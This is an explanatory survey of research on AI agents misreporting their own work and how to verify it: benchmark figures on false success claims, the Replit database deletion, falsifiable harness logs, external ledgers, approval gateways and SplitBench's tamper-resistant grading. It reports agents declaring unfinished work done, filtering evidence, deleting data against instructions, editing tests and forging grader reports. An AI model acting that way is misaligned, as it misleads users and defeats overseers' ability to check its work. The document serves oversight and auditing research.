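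Most of these agents had done real work. The one that reported "Done" had passed 225 tests before it sent the changes to the wrong place. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. A real test result can make a report like this more persuasive than an invented result would, because a reader who checks will find that the test passed.

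In one case the agent also filtered a code checker's output down to a summary line, which gave the number of files examined, and reported "All clean". A later check found an error. The agent may have shortened the output only for convenience, but it still chose the evidence for its own verdict.

The first sample can't be used to estimate how common unfaithful claims are, because it leaves out every one that the user missed or the agent defended. The researchers therefore randomly sampled 500 sessions and examined one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The sessions came from developers who had agreed to log their work in public repositories, so the rate may differ inside companies.

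*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what users complain about. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents or models, and used an AI model to find complaints that an agent had mishandled a delegated task. The model found 6,623 complaints in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted the complaints into 23 categories. Of these complaints, 679 (10.3%) were that an agent had misreported its own actions. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress.

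The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work. People choose what to post about and cannot post about a false report they never noticed. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five kinds of failure. How often Reddit users complained about a failure had almost no correlation with how many survey participants had experienced it. Participants generally rated the failures that were hardest to notice as the most serious, and misreported actions were both serious and hard to notice.

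### Robots that declare success

Robot tasks have physical outcomes, so researchers can check an agent's claims against more than its transcript. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng et al., 2026) tested Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra on 30 simulated tasks, such as building a row of dominoes or inserting a graphics card. Each agent decided when it had finished, and a separate program scored the result without telling the agent.

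Claude Code declared the task complete in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The odds formula shows how little such a declaration is worth. Even if an agent declares completion every time it succeeds, the ratio can be no higher than

**1 / 0.821 ≈ 1.2 for Claude Code, and 1 / 0.709 ≈ 1.4 for Codex**

The published rates imply that both agents declared completion after nearly every success, so these limits are close to the actual ratios. Claude Code succeeded in about 70% of all episodes and in only 74% of those where it declared success. For Codex, the figures were about 72% and 78%. The rare episodes that ended without a declaration were almost all failures.

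The experiment also produced a pattern like the one with subagents. On three of the robot interfaces, Bai and colleagues compared letting Claude Code give one command at a time with letting it write short programs. Claude Code failed in 38 of 90 episodes with single commands and 22 of 90 with programs. But it declared success in 86.4% of its failures with programs, compared with 71.1% with single commands.

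*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results for one agent. It tested nine combinations of model and harness on 25 simulated tasks with a two-armed robot, three times each. An agent ended an attempt by reporting, yes or no, whether it had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, again running in Codex, correctly claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts and falsely claimed it in 3 of its 20 failures. Of the other 17 failures, it admitted 14 and ran out of time in three.

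When this agent claims success, the odds that it actually succeeded therefore rise by a factor of about 6.5. For Claude Opus 5, the factor is about 2.8 in the researchers' own harness and 3.3 in Claude Code.

The same model in the same harness falsely claimed success in 71% of its failures on one benchmark and 15% on the other. Twenty failures is a small sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The tasks differed, and so did the ways to finish. In *RUIBench*, an agent could stop either by declaring the task done or by giving up. In *CodeActionBench*, it could finish and answer "no". An agent that has done most of a task but noticed a flaw may be more likely to admit failure by answering "no" than by giving up. Nobody has tested this by changing only the form of the question.

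The other agents in *CodeActionBench* did less well. Across all nine combinations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended with no claim, nearly always because the agent had reached a limit on time or tool calls. Lyu and colleagues rightly do not count these as honest admissions. The agent falsely claimed success in 74 of the 146 failed attempts that ended with a claim.

### The Replit incident

False reports can also be too pessimistic. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create programs by describing them. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It still ran a command that deleted his production database, the live data that the application used. The database held records on more than 1,000 executives and a similar number of companies.

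When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted deleting the data but told him he could not restore it. He tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover in a few minutes. The agent had truthfully admitted deleting the database, which may have made its next claim, that nobody could restore the data, more believable. Admissions of failure are usually better evidence than claims of success, and *CodeActionBench* recorded only two cases in which an agent reported failure after succeeding. But whether the data could be restored was a separate question from what the agent had done.

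### Why agents overclaim

The benchmarks compare an agent's report with tool calls, files or the position of a robot's blocks. They do not measure intent, so a false report counts the same whether the agent made a mistake or "knew" the report was false. The researchers discuss several possible causes of false reports, and their results are stronger evidence against some than others.

An agent may misreport its work because it loses track of what it has done. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and harnesses may shorten the earlier part of a long session. Smyth and colleagues therefore made sure every set of files fit in the context window of each proprietary model. The largest set took up 76% of the smallest window.

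Runs that had covered less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as runs that had covered nearly all of it. This suggests that forgetting is not the main cause of overclaims. Forgetting should produce more overclaims in runs where the agent had read a lot, since an agent that has opened one proof out of 240 has very little to forget. Lost context may still explain some cases, especially among the open-weight models and among agents that see only summaries from their subagents.

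Another explanation is that the agent misjudges the state of its work, which clearly happens. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to approve, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form in some of its reports and then certified it. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the one it was given.

Yet the agents often had enough evidence to judge correctly. Bai and colleagues took the last images each robot agent received before declaring success and showed them to GPT-6 Astra in a new session. On the 23 tasks where final images could show whether the agent had succeeded, GPT-6 Astra detected 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Codex was also running GPT-6 Astra, so the model could recognise most of the failures behind Codex's false claims when asked directly.

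Codex had mentioned some of the failures. In one episode it was supposed to capture a black king with a white knight. It reported that it had disturbed two pawns and that the knight was lying on its side, but still declared the task complete. Poor vision cannot explain that claim. The agent may have applied a looser standard of success than the scoring program, or may not have compared what it saw with the instructions.

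Telling Claude Code which grasps and placements had failed made little difference. It still declared success in 13 of 16 failed episodes, compared with 14 of 16 without that information.

A third explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Developers train agents partly by having people or programs score their work. If the scorer reads only a convincing summary, a false claim of completion may score as high as real completion, and admitting that the work is unfinished may score lower. Smyth and colleagues also describe how the problem can arise without a faulty scorer, when the training tasks are so easy that agents always finish them. Training then never distinguishes finishing the work from saying it is finished, and the difference appears only later, on a long or tedious task.

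OpenAI has provided some evidence for the first version. It attributed false claims by o3, a model it released in 2025, to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported that training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure reduced the problem. But the three later GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about the cause, because the remedy may have worked only on tasks like those used in training, or later training may have undone it.

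The training explanation fits the results best but is the hardest for outsiders to test, because it could explain almost any pattern of overclaiming. Training could also cause misjudgment, by teaching a model to stop looking for problems once its work seems finished. A developer could separate these causes by training copies of one model on the same tasks, penalising false reports in only some of the copies, and comparing the results on new kinds of work, but none of these studies did that.

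The penalty in such an experiment would need careful design. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. An agent that had opened only one proof could avoid the penalty by replacing "I read all 240 proofs" with "I reviewed the proofs", and the user would still not know that it had skipped the rest.

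## Independent records of what an agent did

A user who doubts that an agent read all 240 proofs can check the record of its run, which should list every file it opened. This record is better evidence than the agent's closing message because the harness, not the model, writes it. But the harness is still part of the system making the claim. A bug, a break-in or a decision by its maker can make it omit events or add ones that never happened, and people who read the record later may not notice because they didn't see the run.

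*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not present at a run can check the harness's record of it. The study is named after the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it.

### What a hash chain protects

Developers often protect a log with a hash chain, which hashes each entry together with the previous hash, much as a TPM does with measurements. An outside party who keeps a copy of the latest hash can detect any later change or deletion. If nobody outside has a copy, the harness can change old entries and recompute the hashes from there on. Even with an outside copy, the chain doesn't reveal entries that the harness left out or that were false when it wrote them. Numbering the entries doesn't expose the missing ones, because the harness numbers only what it writes. A signature shows only which key signed the log, and the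 harness holds that key, so it can sign a false log.

Dai and colleagues showed this with aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to the record aider keeps of its own runs and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain verified for all 28 false records.

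Moving the signature to another program on the same computer does not solve the problem. *CATP* (2026) describes a system that signs a receipt on the agent's own host for each decision to allow or refuse an action. The paper acknowledges that the receipt cannot independently prove that the host was honest.

Dai and colleagues also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for anything stronger. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Only three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, and in each case the framework itself wrote the log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave the remaining framework partial credit where the first had given none.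 The researchers left out Claude Code because its source is not public.

Records can also be incomplete when no one has interfered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator needs a record of them too to know whether a model tried something harmful.

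Such gaps were uncommon elsewhere. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, and SWE-agent wrote nearly all of those 33. A reader cannot tell the misleading records from the reliable ones by reading them alone.

### Readers of altered records

A careful reader might still notice that a record is inconsistent. To test this, Dai and colleagues copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added a single item in each copy. The changes were careful enough that a strong model shown the originals and copies side by side could not pick out the altered ones more often than chance. Readers then judged one record at a time, without seeing the other version.

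| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from clean ones. By the odds formula, a flag from it raises the odds that a record was altered about tenfold. But an auditor usually wants to know whether a record is safe to rely on, so the more useful figure is how much the absence of a flag raises the odds that the record is clean. Claude passed 95% of clean records and 51% of altered ones, so its pass raises those odds by a factor of only about 1.9. For the human readers, the factor is about 1.4.

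Readers did especially badly with omissions. Asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the faithful records (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14). Claude flagged all 14 records with added sentences. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14, the same number as among the faithful records, so it could not tell the two apart.

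The same three models did well at identifying the software fault that the agent had worked on. They were correct in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. Each model also had to quote its evidence and mark which quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude overstated the share that did by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a run may therefore get a correct diagnosis with a misleading account of how well the evidence supports it.

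### A ledger outside the harness

A second writer is a party outside the claimant's control that keeps its own record of the same events. A harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues built a second writer that recorded both. A logging program between the harness and the model copied every request and reply, and the agent's sandbox logged every process that started and every file that changed. The two logs formed a ledger that the harness could not write to. In the final set of runs, the network also blocked every route to the model except the one through the logging program.

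Another program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. It reports items found only in the ledger as omissions, and items found only in the record as inventions or rewrites. Each record format needs a short set of rules for splitting the file into items, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

In the most demanding test, the researchers fixed all the rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records for false content. It correctly reported missing tool calls in 15 of those clean records, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. Passing the comparison multiplies the odds that a record is unaltered by about 33, but this estimate is rough because it depends on only two misses.

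An earlier test shows why it matters that the rules were set in advance. The comparison caught 109 of 115 altered records from runs with another model. But with only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of the 115 clean originals, mostly because of one harmless condition. After reading the records, the researchers added exemptions that reduced the false alarms to one.

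The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get fabrications past the comparison, in two rounds of 50 attempts. Over both rounds, the original rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text. They passed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the program checked only that the ledger contained the sentence. After the first round, the researchers changed one line so that each ledger item could account for only one item in the record. The repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness that the original rule had passed.

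A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers altered the output of a software test so that a failure looked like a pass before the output reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result too. The sandbox had separately logged the test's exit code, a number a program returns to indicate success or failure, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed. A second writer that copies only the conversation can show what the harness sent the model, but not whether it was true.

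The ledger holds only the exit code for the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends that output back to the model. Whoever operates the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This check is weaker when one company supplies both the model and the harness, because an auditor who doubts that company would be comparing two of that company's own records. The experiments also covered only tasks of at most seven minutes.

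Sometimes no single point in a system can record every action, and a company has only several incomplete logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one log lists 80 actions, another lists 60, and 48 appear in both. The first log includes 48 of the second log's 60 actions, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all actions, there were about 100. The two logs together list 92, so about eight are missing from both.

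The estimate assumes that an action missing from one log is no more likely than other actions to be missing from the second log. When the logs were more likely to lose some kinds of action than others, the paper's estimated range contained the true number only 18.7% of the time. With two logs alone, the range was right in only 10 of 277 runs of live agents. The method also needed a record of the system's final state, which is evidence from outside the logs.

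### Turning a claim into something an auditor can check

A second record helps only if people agree on what it should settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses the example of an invented firm whose agent reads the documents for one legal matter, summarises them and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor cannot test this claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, a rule for what counts as approval, or any records.

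Zhao rewrites the firm's statement to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between March 1 and March 31, 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email must fall within a grant, a permission that the firm's authorization server issues. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved it before the agent sent the email. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient at once.

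The auditor receives three logs from three writers:

- The agent writes the **agent log**, which lists the emails it sent.
- The authorization server writes the **grant log**, which lists the permissions that people approved.
- The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, writes the **delivery log**. It computes the hash of each attachment itself.

The firm and the auditor agree on a decision rule before anyone reads the logs. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that even one email broke the policy. It is "supported" only if the records demonstrably include every email in question and each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor must identify the missing record. Zhao then applies the rule to five states of the evidence.

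| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which allow email to any address and include an approval step | Claim undecidable | Settings do not show what the agent sent |
| Email 19: all three logs agree, and a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separately written records match |
| Email 23: a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | Claim contradicted | The policy requires a grant, and a chat confirmation is not one |
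| Email 31: the agent log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable | A grant may have existed |
| A fourth email: the gateway shows four, but the agent's signed log shows three | This email undecidable | A person may have sent it from the same account |

Email 19 alone does not support the claim, because the auditor would still have to match every other delivery in March to a grant. Email 23 is enough to contradict the claim, however many other emails complied. It shows that the approval P-7 requires did not exist, not that the user did not intend to send the email.

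The agent's log passes its signature and hash-chain checks even though it has no entry for the fourth email. The gateway's record shows the discrepancy but not its cause. The agent may have sent the email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or an employee may have sent it. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could tell.

A firm that has broken its policy would do better to lose the grant log than to produce it, so the verdict on email 31 may look too lenient. Zhao addresses this by reporting the loss as a separate record-keeping failure. A customer could go further with a contract that treats an undecidable claim as a failed one, so that missing records count against the firm.

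Zhao built the case for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent.

### The same records in two possible worlds

Zhao also proves that some claims remain undecidable, however carefully the auditor reads. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose that in one possible world, the agent sends emails *a* and *b* with valid grants and records both. In another, it also sends email *c* without a grant and does not record it. An auditor with only the agent log sees the same two entries in both worlds.

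**If records(world 1) = records(world 2), then verdict(world 1) = verdict(world 2)**

The claim is true in the first world and false in the second, so "contradicted" would be wrong in the first and "supported" would be wrong in the second. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" in both. This proves the lemma, which has three consequences.

If an agent could have broken a policy without changing any independent record, no sound rule can support the claim that it complied. The auditor needs a record that would show any violation, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through.

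The lemma also applies to authorisation. If only the agent's side recorded an approval, the records could be identical even if nobody gave it. If an independent log records the approval but leaves out the recipient, the records could be identical even if the person approved a different recipient.

Finally, protecting the agent's own entries cannot show that they are complete. If the agent sends an email and never records it, the signatures, the hash chain and an outsider's copy of the latest hash are the same as if the email had never been sent, so every check still passes.

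Contradicting a claim is easier. It takes only one email that the agent demonstrably sent and a complete grant log with no grant for that email.

The proofs assume that the agent's side may omit actions but never records an action it didn't take. The invented sentences in aider's records show that a faulty harness can break this assumption. Without it, there are more possible worlds to rule out, so supporting a claim becomes no easier and contradicting one becomes harder. In Zhao's case, people and the agent share a mail account, so only the agent's own entry ties email 23 to the agent. If a bug had created that entry, the agent would take the blame for an email that an employee sent.

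The lemma also sets a strict standard, because a sound rule must never be wrong. A relying party that accepts some risk can reach a conclusion sooner. For instance, if a harness's records have matched an outside ledger in thousands of earlier runs, a firm may reasonably trust the next record without a ledger to check it against. That trust rests on the earlier comparisons, so it doesn't extend to a harness whose records have never been checked against an outside source.

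### Approvals for exact arguments

Suppose the agent asks a lawyer, "Email the contract to outside counsel?" and the lawyer clicks "yes". If the system stores only that the lawyer approved, the agent can attach a different file or send the email to a different address. This is another gap between time of check and time of use. P-7 closes it by requiring the grant to include the arguments that determine the email's effect, which are the recipient and the attachment's hash.

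*Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten runtimes, the programs in which agents run. It could measure how approvals worked in eight of them, and in four of those, the action that ran could differ from the one a person had approved.

The proposed remedy is a gateway that the agent cannot reach. The gateway converts the agent's proposed call into a standard description, stores it, and generates the approval message from it, so the agent cannot write a misleading summary. The user's phone signs a hash of the description, and the gateway then executes only the stored description.

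An approval should also work only once, or an agent with permission to make one refund could make it repeatedly. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules about what agents may do, each permit covers one operation with one set of arguments, and the agent uses it up even if the operation fails. A payment that appears to fail may still have gone through, so trying again should require a new decision. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that records each permitted action before it runs, which stops the agent from repeating a one-time operation while its result is still unknown. The system also ties each approval to the state of the data at the time. If an order's status changes after a customer confirms a refund, the confirmation no longer counts.

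The agent must not record the customer's approval itself. If it did, an attacker could hide an instruction in a document to make the agent believe the customer had already agreed, and the agent could record that as fact. *LEANGUARD* treats everything the agent proposes as untrusted and keeps approval records where the agent cannot write to them. The confirmation for email 23 did not meet this requirement, because the agent's own chat interface wrote it.

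Even a well-recorded approval doesn't show that the person understood what they approved. Pollishetty and Cargill could measure whether seven runtimes limited the number of approval requests an agent could send during a run, and none did. Someone who faces fifty requests in an hour may stop reading them. Zhao suggests asking for approval of a defined batch, such as five named documents for one recipient. The person then has one decision to think about, and the auditor can still check each email against the batch.

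### Receipts from the services an agent calls

The firm in Zhao's case has its own mail gateway, but many agents run on another company's computers and call outside services over the internet. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that those services act as second writers. Under this protocol, called Sello, each service signs a receipt for what the agent asked it to do:

1. The agent presents a signed authorization token with each call. The token contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner, and the agent cannot substitute another key without invalidating the signature.
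2. The service checks the token and then performs or refuses the action.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what it received and sent back.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted version with its own key.
5. It submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns a proof that the receipt is in its hash tree.
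6. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, which is attached to every receipt.
7. For each receipt, the owner checks the log's proof and the service's signature, and then decrypts it.

An agent or operator would need the service's signing key to forge a receipt. If someone steals that key, the service can revoke it, and owners then reject any receipt added to the log after the revocation took effect. They go by the log's clock and ignore the time written in the receipt, which a thief could backdate.

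The hashes limit what an owner can learn from a receipt. A receipt for an email need not reveal the recipient, but the owner can hash the arguments in the agent's log and check whether the hashes match those in the receipt. For the airline, a receipt from the payment company could settle whether the $686 refund went through. Creating a receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it to the log.

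Figuera acknowledges two limits. A missing receipt does not mean that nothing happened, because the agent may have used a service that issues no receipts or done its damage without calling any service. The log may also return only some of the receipts it holds, and those will still pass every check. An owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log or by having services submit receipts to several logs, but either precaution adds overhead.

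A service can also collude with the agent's operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened. If the real action would have involved several services, missing receipts from the others are suspicious but don't prove fraud. Sello can't detect the fraud if every service involved colludes.

The largest obstacle is that services have no particular reason to issue receipts. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. But companies don't always need a new protocol, because payment companies, banks and mail systems already keep records for their own purposes. A company that arranges access to those records before a dispute gets much of the benefit of receipts.

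A verifier still has to choose a record that matches the claim. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) considers agents that exchange messages between organisations, such as hospitals. Its verifier accepts that an organisation received a message only if that organisation signed a receipt. A successful transmission or a log entry is not enough, because neither comes from the recipient.

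### Article 12 and the AIMS draft

The European Union's AI Act will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. The article lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Logs for these systems must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

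National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties through an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Whether an agent is covered depends on its use.

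Article 12 does not require anyone other than the system's provider to write a record, and it has no test for whether a log is complete. Under Article 19, the provider also keeps the logs under its control for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A provider could therefore meet the logging duty with a record that it alone wrote and stored. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls also miss the cause of many serious failures, which is confusion between people and AI systems over who is responsible for what.

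The AI Identity Management System (AIMS) is a draft from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) on how agents should identify themselves and get permission. The group adopted it in September 2026 from an earlier proposal by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*. The draft is unfinished, and following its requirements is voluntary.

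The draft's position on approvals matches the verdict on email 23. The July text (IETF, 2026) states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and that developers must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. It suggests getting that grant by sending a request to the user's phone. The draft also acknowledges that mid-task approvals may need more design work.

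The draft's logging rules are weaker. Audit records must be tamper-evident and include the agent's identity, the tool, the action requested, the decision and the time. They need not include the arguments, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent had permission to send an email, without the recipient. *Auditable Agents* (2026), the earlier framework that Zhao builds on, calls such an action covered but not recoverable, because the log shows that it happened but nobody can reconstruct what it was. The draft also leaves each organisation to write its own policy and compliance criteria.

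Zhao recommends that future guidance add the exact arguments to the required fields. It should also ask every organisation to name a second writer to record each kind of consequential action, and to compare the two records routinely.

Keeping more records also means storing more personal data, since a log of every email an agent sends shows whom the firm's clients are talking to. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) similarly recommends reserving tamper-evident storage for the records that an audit depends on. A firm can follow that advice only if it first decides which claims it expects to defend.

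## Testing an agent's work outside its control

A complete log can show that an agent edited a program, but not that the program works. Somebody usually has to run the program to find that out. This is harder than checking an invoice, because a program can act on its surroundings while someone tests it. A program that runs alongside the software that grades it may be able to affect its own grade.

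This matters most for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that developers use to compare agents. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto et al., 2026) reports that audits in 2026 found this weakness in most popular agent benchmarks.

Moving the tests to a clean computer doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent's program still has to run there. An ordinary software test runs the program and compares its output with the right answer in the same place. The part that makes the comparison is called the test oracle. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a grading system that moves the oracle somewhere the agent's program never runs.

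### How SplitBench grades a task

One of its tasks concerns a small programming language called ABS. The agent has to extend the language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which asks for every second letter, returns "ace". SplitBench grades the work as follows:

1. The agent works in its own environment, which contains the task's instructions but not the hidden answers. It can run its own tests there, but their results don't count.
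2. When the agent stops, SplitBench shuts down that environment and copies the files the agent changed in the folders meant for its work. These files are the "candidate". Changes to the test files, or to software elsewhere on the machine, stay behind.
3. SplitBench adds the candidate to a clean copy of the original environment. It starts a fresh copy for each test, or for each group of tests that belong together, with no network access.
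4. The oracle sends in the inputs, such as "abcdef"[::2], without the answers. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code on them and reports what comes out.
5. SplitBench checks that the report has the right format and size.
6. The oracle compares the reported values with the answers, which only it holds, and gives the verdict.

SplitBench treats everything in the test environment as untrusted, including its own adapter. The agent's code may take over the adapter and report that every test passed, but the oracle ignores that claim and checks only the output values. To pass, a forged report must contain the right values for inputs the code has not received before. If the tests are good, producing those values means solving the task. The customer in Freivalds' check gets a similar benefit by choosing the random numbers after the server has committed to its answer.

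The grading code can be public, and only the hidden test data and each run's random seed have to stay secret. If the agent's code crashes or runs out of time, it fails the test, so the agent gains nothing by breaking the environment. If SplitBench itself fails, the attempt gets no verdict and never counts as a pass.

### Conversion and agreement

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert all 202 tasks in two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and succeeded with 180. AI agents did most of the conversion, with one rewriting each task's grading and another looking for faults. The median cost was about $10 per task. The second agent raised problems with 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them, and in 67 tasks at least one of the problems it raised was a security problem.

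Fourteen of the 22 failures came from limits of the design. For example, SplitBench cannot grade a program on its speed, because the agent's code controls the environment where the timing would happen. It also cannot yet grade a service that has to keep running.

To test whether the converted tasks kept the original standard, the researchers had two ordinary agents, running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, attempt them, then graded each attempt with both SplitBench and the original grader. The two graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In another twelve, the agent had altered the test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. The original grader used those files, while SplitBench used the benchmark's own test files. The last disagreement involved a program whose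 results varied between runs.

### Attempts to cheat

High agreement is weak evidence of security, because those two agents were not instructed to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore served as an attacker, with instructions to get a pass on each task without solving it. In the harder test for SplitBench, the attacker could read all the grading code but not the hidden data. SplitBench rejected 126 of the attacker's 168 completed attempts (75%). When the attacker had only a description of the design, SplitBench rejected 84% of 139 attempts.

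None of the passes came from a flaw in SplitBench itself. But the attacker made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, and its instructions forbade it to break out of its container. A more persistent attacker might do better.

The researchers also report that the conversions rejected all 429 attacks the converting agents had devised, while the original graders accepted 230 of them. A conversion had to reject every attack to enter the study, so the first figure was guaranteed and the second is more informative.

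The odds formula puts the 75% in perspective. Even if every correct solution passes, a pass by an informed attacker raises the odds that it solved the task by a factor of at most

**1 / 0.25 = 4**

In a smaller trial against the original graders, 71 of 96 completed attempts passed, so the factor can be at most about 1.4. This comparison is rough because the model's safeguards interrupted most of the trial. Neither limit applies to an ordinary agent that is trying to do the task.

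### What separation does not repair

In 33 of its 42 passes, the informed attacker exploited weak tests that came with the original tasks. In one task, the agent must count the tokens (the small units of text that a language model reads) in a dataset and write the number to a file. The test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so a file with several answers passes if one of them is right.

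CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explained in 2025 that an automated grader may not capture everything the evaluator wants. For example, the evaluator may want the agent to fix a fault, while the grader checks only whether the code passes certain tests. Moving the grader out of the agent's reach keeps the agent from altering the tests, but the agent could still pass them without fixing the fault.

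Weak tests turned up in 34 of the 180 tasks across both levels of knowledge. These tests need to be made stricter, and attacks like these show which ones to start with.

Of the informed attacker's other nine passes, five relied on answers that were already public. In three, the code returned the right values without doing the work the task asked for, which the oracle could not detect because it doesn't check how a program arrives at a value. The last came from a mistake in a conversion.

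The separation is also incomplete. Many DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. Rewriting them all would have taken too much work, so 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks still rely on the original testing software to report the results of these tests. The agent's code could forge that report, but the forgery alone would not be enough to pass, because the oracle checks the requested feature by its output.

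### Gates on live work

SplitBench can test a copy of the agent's work because the work is a set of files. But an agent that moves a meeting or sends a refund has changed a real system before anyone checks. The system can still keep the task from being marked as done until a check passes. This check, called a completion gate, should read the state of the system instead of the agent's message.

An experiment in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) illustrates why an agent's work should be tested outside its control. An agent made a series of changes meant to improve a result, and a simulation of users, which the agent could not reach, measured whether they did. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. Because the agent always claimed success, its claims carried no information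 about which changes had worked. When the system accepted changes on the agent's word, it lost 19% of its best result to later changes that made the result worse.

Reading the work more carefully did not make an AI judge reliable. Park and Choi had a judge read the full text of the work, each change and its own earlier verdicts. It rejected 38% of the real improvements, and 44% of the rounds it accepted had made the result worse. On a different task, where the text alone showed whether the work met its specification, the judge stopped accepting changes that only looked like improvements. This was a small pilot with one agent, but it suggests that the judge struggled with the first task mainly because it lacked evidence.

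### Checking that nothing else changed

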